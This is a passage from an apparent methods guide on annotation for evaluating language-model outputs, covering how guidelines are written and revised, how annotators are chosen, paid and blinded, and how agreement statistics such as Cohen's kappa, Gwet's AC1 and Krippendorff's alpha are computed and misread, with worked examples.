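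Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The choice of criterion didn't explain much of the disagreement either. In a separate analysis of which cases caused disagreement, it accounted for between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Across themes, disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria on whether the model expressed suitable uncertainty to 30% for criteria on whether it asked for missing information. Wording could still matter, because physicians had already agreed on these 34 criteria, so the worst-written ones had probably been removed before the analysis began.

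Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate process, a group had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or written ambiguously, 13.4% of cases where the medical question had no settled answer, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree on how to judge a response to an open medical question if they know what the user was asking.

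A protocol designer could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing details to the case, such as the patient's age or current medication. The gain might be small, since these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because the same physician would answer differently on another day. The data can't show how much, because no physician judged the same case twice.

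### Whether separate criteria raise agreement or move the disagreement

Narrower questions can make scores more consistent. In the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, annotators' scores for long summaries were closer together when they judged individual clauses instead of giving the whole summary one rating. But those annotators all received the same clauses. Annotators who have to list the items to judge themselves may disagree about what to include.

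Shah and colleagues provide the best evidence of this. Two clinicians independently wrote weighted criteria for each of 823 consultations. The researchers then had a language model use each list of criteria to score the notes its clinician had chosen as best and worst. They accepted the list only if the best note scored higher in every comparison across three scoring runs. The accepted lists therefore reflected at least the clinicians' clearest preferences, and the median gap between the two notes' scores was 83 points out of 100.

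The researchers then ranked the same ten notes for each consultation twice, once with each clinician's list. Across seven versions of the AI system, the median Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Without ties, the two rankings would put roughly 70% to 80% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The lower values came from the later versions, whose notes were mostly good and so harder to tell apart.

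Repeated scoring runs on the same note and list had a median difference of zero, so most of the disagreement must have come from what the clinicians listed and how heavily they weighted each item. Canvas Medical, which makes the AI system, funded the study and employed several of its authors, but it had no obvious reason to want its clinicians to disagree.

Many benchmarks settle disagreements over which criteria to include before anyone measures agreement. In PanCanBench, two oncology fellows wrote criteria for each question, a language model merged the lists, and a third fellow decided what to keep. The kappa of 0.518 measures agreement between two people applying the finished list, so it doesn't show whether another fellow would have kept the same criteria.

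The lists can also include more than a good answer would normally contain. To set a passing mark for ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 cases and other physicians grade the answers, which met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. The answers may have been too brief, or the lists may have included details that a practising doctor would leave out, and high agreement between graders wouldn't show which explanation was right.

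Splitting a judgement into criteria is still worthwhile, because it turns a vague difference of opinion into specific questions people can discuss. If one clinician wants the drug dose in the note and another doesn't, they can settle it once instead of giving different scores to every note. A team that uses written criteria should have two people independently draft lists for a sample of cases, score the same outputs with both lists, and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, the team needs to agree on what the lists should contain before collecting more labels.

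## Instructions, training and the choice of annotators

A rule in the instructions can settle a question such as whether every note should give the drug dose. But if a team wants to know what each annotator prefers, a rule would hide those preferences. Designers need to decide whether to set a rule or collect preferences before they write the instructions, because the choice also determines how to interpret disagreements.

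### One reading for everyone, or each annotator's own

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under prescriptive instructions, all annotators apply the one interpretation set out in the guidelines. Under descriptive instructions, each annotator gives their own view, as in a survey. "Does the evidence support this claim under the rules below?" is a prescriptive question, and "Did this answer help you?" is a descriptive one.

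The researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

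Asking about "criteria" made no difference without detailed guidelines. Annotators who had only a short definition probably relied on their own views, as the team with the least guidance in the experiment with nine students seems to have done. Neither experiment shows that detailed guidelines make labels more correct.

Factuality annotation needs prescriptive instructions because facts such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened don't depend on an annotator's opinion. The instructions should also settle whether evidence that someone is a "Colombian singer" refutes the claim that the person is "Canadian", so that such cases are labeled the same way throughout the dataset.

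Annotators can judge relevance by rules or, in a descriptive task, by their own opinion. If the protocol states what the searcher needs, rules can specify what meets that need. If a developer wants to know whether users find the answers relevant, it is better to ask those users a descriptive question. This takes many people per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study of toxic language that had 641 annotators but only 15 texts.

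Under prescriptive instructions, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Under descriptive instructions, it may be a real difference of opinion or a careless slip. Showing annotators some items twice helps to distinguish these two. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which "X rather than Y" contrasts in research papers annoyed them. They agreed with their own earlier answers about what was annoying far more than with each other, so most of the disagreement was about taste, which a majority vote would have hidden.

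### What goes into a guideline

A prescriptive guideline needs at least five parts. The wording in the table is invented, for a task on factual correctness.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Supported" means the evidence shows that the claim was true on the reference date. |
| Decision steps | First check that the page is about the same thing as the claim. Then compare every name, date and number. |
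| Borderline case | The Eiffel Tower's inauguration was in March 1889, but the public couldn't go up until May. Accept either month as its opening. |
| Worked example | Claim: "The tower opened in 1899." Evidence: "It opened in 1889." Label: refuted, because the years conflict. |
| When unsure | Choose the more likely label, tick "unsure" and write down what made you hesitate. |

The order of the steps matters. An annotator who compares dates first may refute a correct claim with a page about Blackpool Tower.

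Rules can also contradict each other, especially when they are written at different times. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for labelling whether political leaders claim credit, share it or merely describe events. One clarification classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while the general guidance counted credit for future actions as credit. The researchers resolved the conflict by basing the label on who gets the credit, whatever the tense. The annotators in that study were language models, but people would have had the same trouble with the instructions.

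Telling annotators which label to choose when in doubt pushes the labels in one direction. Bokov and colleagues told physicians to give the lower score if a flaw could affect the patient, which makes sense when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. Otherwise, an "unsure" box records doubtful cases without shifting the results.

However, the box won't reveal most disputes, because two people who read a rule differently may both feel sure. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three annotators score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective) and state how certain they were. Certainty had almost no relation to disagreement (a correlation of −0.09).

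*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, along with the label. This takes extra time, but it lets a reviewer see whether two annotators used different rules or applied the same rule differently.

### Examples that annotators copy

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test items after reading examples. For each benchmark, they identified the most common wording pattern in the examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' items followed it. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions.

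Some of this overlap could be natural, because "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. In a small experiment, ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples:

| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The examples increased both patterns, although "how long" was common even without them. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain.

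These percentages don't apply to judging tasks, since an annotator who only picks a label has no wording to copy. Examples might still narrow what annotators look for. If every "refuted" example contains a wrong date, annotators may check dates carefully but skim names. Parmar and colleagues didn't test this, but varying the examples by type of error takes little effort.

One of their remedies is to show each worker a different random selection of examples. This is sensible for writing tasks, but in a prescriptive judging task it could give annotators different ideas of where the boundary between two labels lies, so they should all see the same borderline cases. The original finding is most relevant when annotators write something themselves, such as a list of claims, a description of an error or a set of criteria.

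### Revising the guideline

A first draft will have gaps. The usual remedy is a cycle of five steps:

1. Pilot the draft. At least two people label the same items independently. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests 40 to 50 articles.
2. Compare the labels. Calculate agreement and see which pairs of labels annotators confuse.
3. Discuss the disagreements. Each annotator explains their choice and points to the rule they relied on.
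4. Rewrite the guideline. A general rule is more useful than a verdict on one item, and some labels may need merging or splitting.
5. Retest the new version on fresh items, with annotators again working alone.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers check their labels, recommends choosing as many difficult cases as possible for the pilot. It also recommends that the project's managers or experts do the first rounds before the intended annotators try the task. The annotators' trial is essential because the people who designed the task may rely on knowledge they never wrote down. The final retest should use a random sample, since agreement on hard cases doesn't indicate how reliable the labels will be on ordinary ones.

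Annotators can resolve their disagreements through discussion and still leave the guidelines inadequate. For *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers judged whether adjectives in biomedical texts were promotional. They disagreed on 119 of 550 items and resolved most of them by talking, but their guidelines still didn't work for "emerging" and "latest". *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if annotators need training, the written guidelines are deficient. If so, anything a trainer has to explain aloud belongs in the next version of the guidelines.

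Revising guidelines repeatedly doesn't always produce consistent agreement. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), annotators split German administrative documents into single facts. Their agreement remained highly variable after several rounds of detailed guidelines, which covered pronouns, conditionals and conjunctions. This evidence is limited because only three documents had two human annotators, but the idea of a "fact" may have been too loose for extra rules to fix.

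In *SPOT* (2025), a French dataset of online comments, three annotators coded ten difficult cases, discussed them and updated the rules. Two additional experts then independently labelled 500 comments, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. Because the two experts were new to the task, the result is better evidence than most retests provide that other trained people could use the guidelines.

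The instructions should stay fixed after the last revision. Artstein and Poesio point out that adding rules during labelling makes the data unsuitable for measuring whether others could reproduce the labels. If a serious gap later requires a new rule, someone has to relabel the earlier items it affects.

### Why agreement rises on items that annotators have discussed

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 claims, discuss the other 20 and settle 18 of them. Agreement on the 100 claims is now 98%, but it would be just as high if one annotator had given in every time. If the new rules prevent half of such disputes, the pair will agree on about 90 of the next 100 claims, a rate that can only be measured on new claims.

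Agreement can also rise without discussion or new rules if researchers choose items because annotators disagreed on them. Some of those disagreements were slips, which people are unlikely to repeat on the same items. Gailit and colleagues selected 250 texts, 220 of them because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. On these texts, the initial scores of any two annotators were weakly or even negatively correlated. Four months later, two of the annotators scored the texts again without discussing them, and the correlation between their scores was 0.68. They had mostly returned to their usual level of agreement, since their correlation on the full set of 1,000 texts had been 0.63.

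Both problems affect *MindTailor* (2026), in which five people rated emotional-support responses. Initial agreement was low, so the researchers refined the rating instructions and had the 40% of samples with the widest spread of scores rated again, mainly by the people whose scores were furthest from the median. They then reported an agreement coefficient of 0.645. The clearer instructions may have helped, but replacing outlying scores tends to raise agreement anyway.

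Retesting with the same annotators may not show whether the guidelines work for others. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) warns that repeatedly discussing guidelines with one person can overfit the guidelines to that person. New annotators may agree less, but their result is closer to what another team would get.

### A two-step search for reliable crowdworkers

Good instructions only help if annotators read them. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for dependable workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

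In the first step, the qualification task, workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a summary, including faithfulness. They restated the instructions in their own words, then judged three summaries. The researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. The last document came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers, which was meant to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

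The second step, the endurance task, took about an hour. To pass, workers had to finish reading ten documents and rating four summaries of each, from 1 to 10, for how well the summaries captured the important information.

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Passed the qualification task | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
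| Finished it | 12 |

The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. All 12 then accepted a new task, comparing the information in summaries with a reference, and eight finished it within a week. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had met only the basic entry requirements, so a high approval rate was a poor guide to reliability.

Filtering the unselected workers afterwards was less effective. Dropping those who worked too fast or did fewer than three tasks barely changed their agreement. A statistical method that estimates each worker's competence raised alpha to 0.380. Stricter settings raised it further but left some tasks with no workers.

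The selected workers were not demonstrably more correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and expert judgments was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. This interval is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since their own alpha was 0.52.

The design of the search helps explain why high agreement might not bring accuracy. Workers had to match the researchers' answers on only three summaries, and the endurance task tested whether they would keep going. Zhang, Mille and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance task, which would improve it with little extra work.

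### Crowdworkers, trained staff, experts and authors

Crowdworkers suit descriptive studies that need many opinions, and simple judgements for which a short test can screen workers. Trained staff are better when the guidelines are long, because they can learn the rules once and apply them for months. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* cites an earlier review of many studies, which found that agreement rose with the intensity of training. But the paper notes that few studies have measured how much the standard quality checks help.

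A test after training confirms that people have understood the task. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of security research, 32 trained annotators took a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%. All passed, with a median score of 97%. Pairs of annotators later agreed on 90% of the main labels. If they had stayed 97% accurate and made independent mistakes, they would have agreed on at least 94% (0.97 × 0.97), so the real material may have been harder than the test.

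Careful readers without subject expertise can check some kinds of error. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two native speakers of each of four languages to identify hallucinations that a model had deliberately inserted into a text. Average kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. However, the annotators saw the original text beside the altered version, which made the errors much easier to find than in an ordinary model answer.

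Domain experts are necessary when the evidence needs interpretation, as with the physicians who judged second opinions on difficult cases. Their expertise doesn't make a vague criterion precise. When three language-generation researchers did the endurance task, the highest kappa between any two was only 0.27. Experts also make mistakes on hidden items with known answers.

Authors sometimes annotate their own data, as two did in auditing relevance labels for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Because they know what each label means, they are useful in a pilot, but their agreement is hard to interpret. Artstein and Poesio warn that experts who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know the purpose of the research, even if the written instructions are poor. Having an outsider label a sample from the instructions alone would test whether the agreement depends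 on that shared knowledge.

### Blinding, workload and pay

Blinding means hiding information that could bias a judgement, such as which model wrote an answer or how a program has already labelled it. When Zhang, Feng and Zhou checked their automatic judges against human labels for 492 sentences, they hid the judges' predictions and the benchmark's labels from the annotator. Otherwise the annotator might have copied them, making the judges look more accurate than they were. Even with a model's name removed, annotators may recognise its style or formatting.

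Workload is harder to control because practice can improve labels while fatigue can make them worse. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) studied six in-house annotators who had spent at least six months picking the best of five summaries. They then switched to a new screen with a highlighting tool and were asked to rank as many of the best summaries as they chose. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The screen and the task changed together, so the study can't show which caused the fall, but early labels on a new form are probably best treated as practice.

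All six annotators said the highlighting tool was useful, although one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel obliged to praise their employer's software. Records of what annotators do are therefore a useful check on what they report.

Measurements of fatigue are scarcer. Seven of the 19 people who started the endurance task gave up, but the study didn't test whether the others became less accurate. Judgements can also drift for reasons other than tiredness. One of Gailit and colleagues' annotators thought they had rated a text as more objective when it followed several subjective ones. Giving each annotator a different random order keeps such effects from always falling on the same items.

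Low pay may have contributed to the drop-out. Zhang, Mille and colleagues list hourly rates of $2 for the qualification task and $7.50 for the endurance task, and they didn't try higher ones. Gooding and colleagues paid a daily rate regardless of output so that annotators had no reason to rush. Bonuses can backfire if annotators aim for the bonus instead of the correct label. For example, a bonus for matching the majority rewards annotators for guessing what others will choose.

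### A calibration workshop and anonymous models

*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, January 2026) combined several of these safeguards. The study collected French and German articles in which news organisations had checked a claim. Three language models extracted the evidence from each article and wrote a justification for the verdict. For 50 claims per language, annotators paid as research assistants scored the outputs from 0 to 10, in half-point steps, for correctness, coherence and completeness. Two people scored the German outputs and one scored the French.

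Before scoring began, the researchers held a calibration workshop where the annotators went through the guideline and scoring rules and worked on examples together. During scoring, the annotators saw the models only as A, B and C. The researchers changed which model had which letter from claim to claim, so nobody could learn that "A" was usually good. They revealed the names after all the scoring was finished.

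Agreement on the German outputs was still hard to interpret. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.157, while Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance differently, averaged 0.764. The researchers attribute the gap to clustered scores, and 73% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. The guideline had told annotators to use the whole scale, but this evidently didn't spread the scores enough.

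These figures also compare each annotator's average score across the three models. Suppose one annotator gives the models 9, 7 and 5, and the other gives them 5, 7 and 9. Both averages are 7, so they appear to agree perfectly despite ranking the models in opposite orders. Since the study used the scores to compare models, agreement on each model's score would have been more informative.

Under the guideline, evidence in the wrong category counts against both coherence and correctness, so one mistake can lower two scores. The workshop may not have resolved this overlap. The guideline handles missing evidence well, since it treats an empty category as correct if the article contains no evidence of that kind.

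The workshop examples came from the same set of claims that the annotators went on to evaluate, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them from the agreement figures. Using separate claims for the workshop would have avoided any doubt about whether the figures include them.

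## Measuring agreement between annotators

Most studies report agreement as a single coefficient, usually Cohen's kappa. This coefficient can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same, as they will be if annotators check a model that rarely makes mistakes.

### When one label is rare

In this invented example, two annotators label 100 claims from an accurate model:

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
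|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A: unsupported | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims, just like the annotators in the earlier example, who used each label half the time and had a kappa of 0.80. But two people who each choose "supported" for 93% of claims will often agree by chance. Chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

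Raw agreement and kappa can also move in opposite directions in real data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. On answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, pairs of physicians agreed 89.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.618. On answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed 82.9% of the time, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.656.

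Kappa depends on how common each label is, and statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Gwet (2008) argues in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that it is, because kappa can fall when the annotators are just as skilled as before. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of claims correctly, whatever the true label, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on about 90% of claims. Kappa is 0.81 if half the claims are false, but 0.45 if only 5% are.

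However, the labels really are less useful in that case. There are so many true claims to mislabel that half of the claims each annotator marks as false will be true. The lower kappa reflects this, but it doesn't show whether the cause is careless annotators or a shortage of false claims.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

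1. An annotator either knows the right label or guesses by tossing a fair coin.
2. Annotators can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and then they agree half the time.
3. Nobody can see which labels were guesses. Gwet estimates the share of claims with a guess as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of claims given one of the labels.
4. Chance agreement is half of that, or 2p(1 − p).

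In the example, p is 0.93, so someone guessed on an estimated 26% of the claims. Chance agreement is 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

The estimate in step 3 is the weak point. When the labels split evenly, it implies that someone guessed on every claim. If that were true, the annotators would agree on about half the claims, not the 90 in the earlier example. Gwet's reason for treating an even split as a sign of guessing applies when the true labels are lopsided, and a researcher may not know whether they are.

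*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that 2p(1 − p) is also the rate at which two independent annotators would *disagree*. AC1 can therefore be high for annotators who show no sign of telling the labels apart. The last row of this table is the paper's example, and the other rows apply the same formulas to invented annotators.

| Two annotators labelling 100 claims | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
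|---|---|---|---|
| Each label used half the time | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The skewed example | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Both choose "supported" for 93% of claims without reading them | 0.87 | 0 | 0.85 |
| One chooses "supported" every time, the other 93 times | 0.93 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Both choose "supported" 90 times but never agree on an "unsupported" claim | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

An annotator who clicks "supported" on everything gets a higher AC1 than the pair in the skewed example. This matters for factuality labels because annotators who don't check properly tend to mark claims as supported.

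When agreement coefficients differ, some researchers treat the higher one as the true one. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the outputs of an automated system, and kappa fell to 0.000 on tasks where one of them always chose the same label. The paper attributes this to the skewed labels and cites AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But when an annotator always chooses the same label, the data can't show whether they would recognise an error.

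*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for a question on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. This can't be right. When raters agree on every item, kappa is 1 if they used more than one score and undefined (zero divided by zero) if they gave every item the same score.

### Agreement on each label

Looking at each label separately is more informative than choosing between kappa and AC1. For each label, divide twice the number of claims to which both annotators gave it by the total number of times they used it:

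- Supported: 2 × 88 / (93 + 93) ≈ 0.95
- Unsupported: 2 × 2 / (7 + 7) ≈ 0.29

These annotators agree on which claims to pass but mostly disagree on which to fail. If the study is meant to find errors, 0.29 is the relevant figure.

Each result is an F1 score calculated by treating one annotator's labels as correct, and swapping the annotators gives the same score. Macro-F1, the average of the two scores, is 0.62. Two annotators who labelled independently at these rates would average a macro-F1 of 0.50, or 0.33 with three labels.

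When there are two labels and one annotator uses each label as often as the other does, kappa equals twice macro-F1 minus 1. Reporting both is therefore redundant, but the F1 score for each label shows where the annotators disagree.

Long checklists can also hide disagreement. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), three annotators checked a sentence for 31 types of bias, and one ticked two types that neither of the others had ticked. Average agreement was still 89%, because everyone had left most of the boxes blank. A form with many types of factual error would have the same problem.

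If one label is rare, researchers can sample more of it. In *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), one person checked GPT-4o's labels on 180 answers, half of which the model had marked as hallucinated. The person and the model agreed on 91.1% of the answers, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.82. The balanced sample gives a clearer test of both labels, but its overall agreement rate doesn't apply to a dataset where one label is much more common.

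### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who have both labelled every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators, but every item needs the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn from the whole study, whichever items they belong to. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical scale, the difference is often the squared distance between the scores.

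The choice of distance function affects alpha. Philipp and colleagues also asked their physicians to rate each question as easy, medium or hard, and scored these as 0, 1 and 2. With squared distances, a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one between "easy" and "medium". Alpha for difficulty was 0.208, which indicates much less agreement than on whether answers were correct.

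Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing because it uses whatever pairs of ratings exist, but it can't correct for labels that are missing systematically. The physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. If abstentions remove the cases on which physicians would have disagreed, alpha will be higher than it would have been with a full set of labels.

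When two annotators use unordered labels and none are missing, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes them as equivalent in this case. They differ because kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, whereas alpha pools the frequencies. If one annotator marks 10 of 100 claims as unsupported and the other marks those 10 and 20 more, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38.

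### When nearly every rating is a 5

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, tested ways of searching the Danish National Encyclopedia to answer users' questions. Three annotators independently rated 100 answers from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Average rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the sources | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Quality of the retrieved sources | 4.21 | 0.60 |

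Hussain and Nielbo argue that the alpha of 0.01 does not reflect genuine disagreement, because even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0 if nearly every item had the same rating.

If annotators agree on the rating of every item, observed disagreement is 0 and Krippendorff's alpha is 1, even if only a few items score below 5. If every rating is a 5, expected disagreement is also 0 and alpha is undefined.

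An alpha of 0.01 means two ratings of the same answer differed almost as much as two ratings of different answers. When one annotator took points off an answer, the others were hardly more likely to take points off that answer than off any other.

The disagreements may still have been small. An average of 4.78 means that the annotators took off about 66 points across 300 ratings. If they never went below 4, they never differed by more than a point. We can reasonably conclude that they found the answers mostly faithful, but the ratings are poor evidence that one answer is more faithful than another. Either the answers hardly differed, or the annotators couldn't detect the differences consistently.

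The annotators' average faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.59 with those of an automatic judge, which is too high for the lost points to be just noise. Perhaps one annotator found most of the problems while the others gave nearly everything a 5. That would be real disagreement, and publishing each annotator's scores would show whether it happened.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) has a similar case. Two annotators gave the same score for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11 even with partial credit for near misses. They evidently agreed little on which summaries deserved the less common score.

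### Weighted kappa and the place of neutral

Weighted kappa gives that partial credit by assigning a cost to each kind of disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed cost / cost expected by chance

The penalty for a disagreement grows in proportion to the distance between the labels with linear weights, and to the square of that distance with quadratic weights. Both require the labels to have an order, and it isn't obvious that entailment, neutral and contradiction do.

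Suppose two teams, each with two annotators, label 100 sentence pairs. Every annotator chooses entailment 40 times, neutral 20 times and contradiction 40 times, and the annotators in each team disagree on 20 pairs. In team X, half the disagreements are between neutral and entailment, and half are between neutral and contradiction. In team Y, all the disagreements are between entailment and contradiction.

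| Cost of confusing neutral with another label | Cost of confusing entailment with contradiction | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 (linear) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 (quadratic) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Weighting makes team X look better and team Y look worse, even though no labels have changed. The effect could be large in real data. In the textual entailment pilot that Voorhees analysed, nearly all the disagreements involved "unknown", and counting each of those as half a disagreement would reduce the observed disagreement rate from 17% to about 9%.

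Linear weights are reasonable if neutral means that the evidence leaves the claim about as likely to be true as false. But an off-topic source also gets the label neutral, even though it provides no evidence about the claim. When annotators check claims against retrieved sources, it is better to treat neutral as a separate category, with no partial credit. TREC's labels of full, partial and no support are ordered, so weights make more sense there.

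How heavily a disagreement counts can also depend on how the labels will be used. Under a faithfulness rule, neutral and contradicted claims both fail, so confusing them doesn't change the verdict. A researcher could merge the two labels before calculating kappa, but should still publish the original labels.

### How many items and annotators

A coefficient from a small sample is only an estimate. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced example of 100 claims, but from −0.09 to 0.56 in the skewed one. The second interval is too wide to distinguish useless labels from fairly good ones. Halving its width would take about 400 claims, unless the researcher samples more of the rare label.

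A confidence interval for agreement will be too narrow if it is calculated as though related items were independent. Mistakes on claims from the same answer, for example, tend to cluster. Philipp and colleagues accounted for this by bootstrapping whole questions. They drew 200 questions at random from their set of 200, allowing repeats, and kept all the ratings attached to each one. They then recalculated agreement, repeated the whole process 1,000 times, and used the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

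Researchers can estimate the loss of precision in advance:

effective number of claims = claims / (1 + (claims per answer − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between claims from the same answer. If r is 0.2, 200 claims from 20 answers provide only as much information as about 71 independent claims. Labelling fewer claims from each of more answers would give a more precise result for the same number of labels.

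Published sample sizes are a rough guide at best. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, used a table that lists 59 cases as the number needed to test kappa against 0.50 with 90% power. That number also depends on the kappa the researcher expects and on how common each label is. For simple agreement between a person and GPT-4o, Alansari and colleagues put the margin of error at about 5 percentage points with 180 answers and 9 with 60.

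Labeling more items doesn't show whether different annotators would agree equally well. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the usual variance formulas account for the selection of items but not of annotators. Two annotators are enough to calculate a coefficient, but it describes only that pair. Having several people label a shared subset gives some idea of how much agreement varies between pairs, as with the ten physicians, who formed 45 pairs.

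If the final score is an average of several ratings, it will be more reliable than any one annotator's. A standard formula estimates by how much:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In this formula, k is the number of annotators and r is the reliability of one. The encyclopedia study's alpha of 0.50 for relevance suggests a reliability of about 0.75 for the average of three ratings. For faithfulness, averaging three ratings would raise reliability from 0.01 to only 0.03, so a few more annotators wouldn't make the ratings reliable.

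### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers interpret kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Krippendorff's convention for alpha is stricter, requiring 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

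Vach and Gerke warn against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. In the skewed example, the same agreement would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *RupeeBias* (2026) applies the scale to another coefficient, PABAK, which only rescales raw agreement (with two labels, it is twice the agreement rate minus 1). The study's validators accepted nearly all of the translations they checked, so an "almost perfect" PABAK is weak evidence that they agreed on the bad ones.

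A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how people will use the labels. Labels with a kappa of 0.6 may be good enough to rank very different systems but too unreliable to decide which claims to delete. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to judge agreement against a replication of the same task instead of a universal cutoff. Replication takes more work, but it shows what level of agreement the task allows.

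### What a report of agreement should contain

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever looks best, and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it. A full report needs a little more:

- the number of items and annotators, how many people labelled each item, and whether they worked independently
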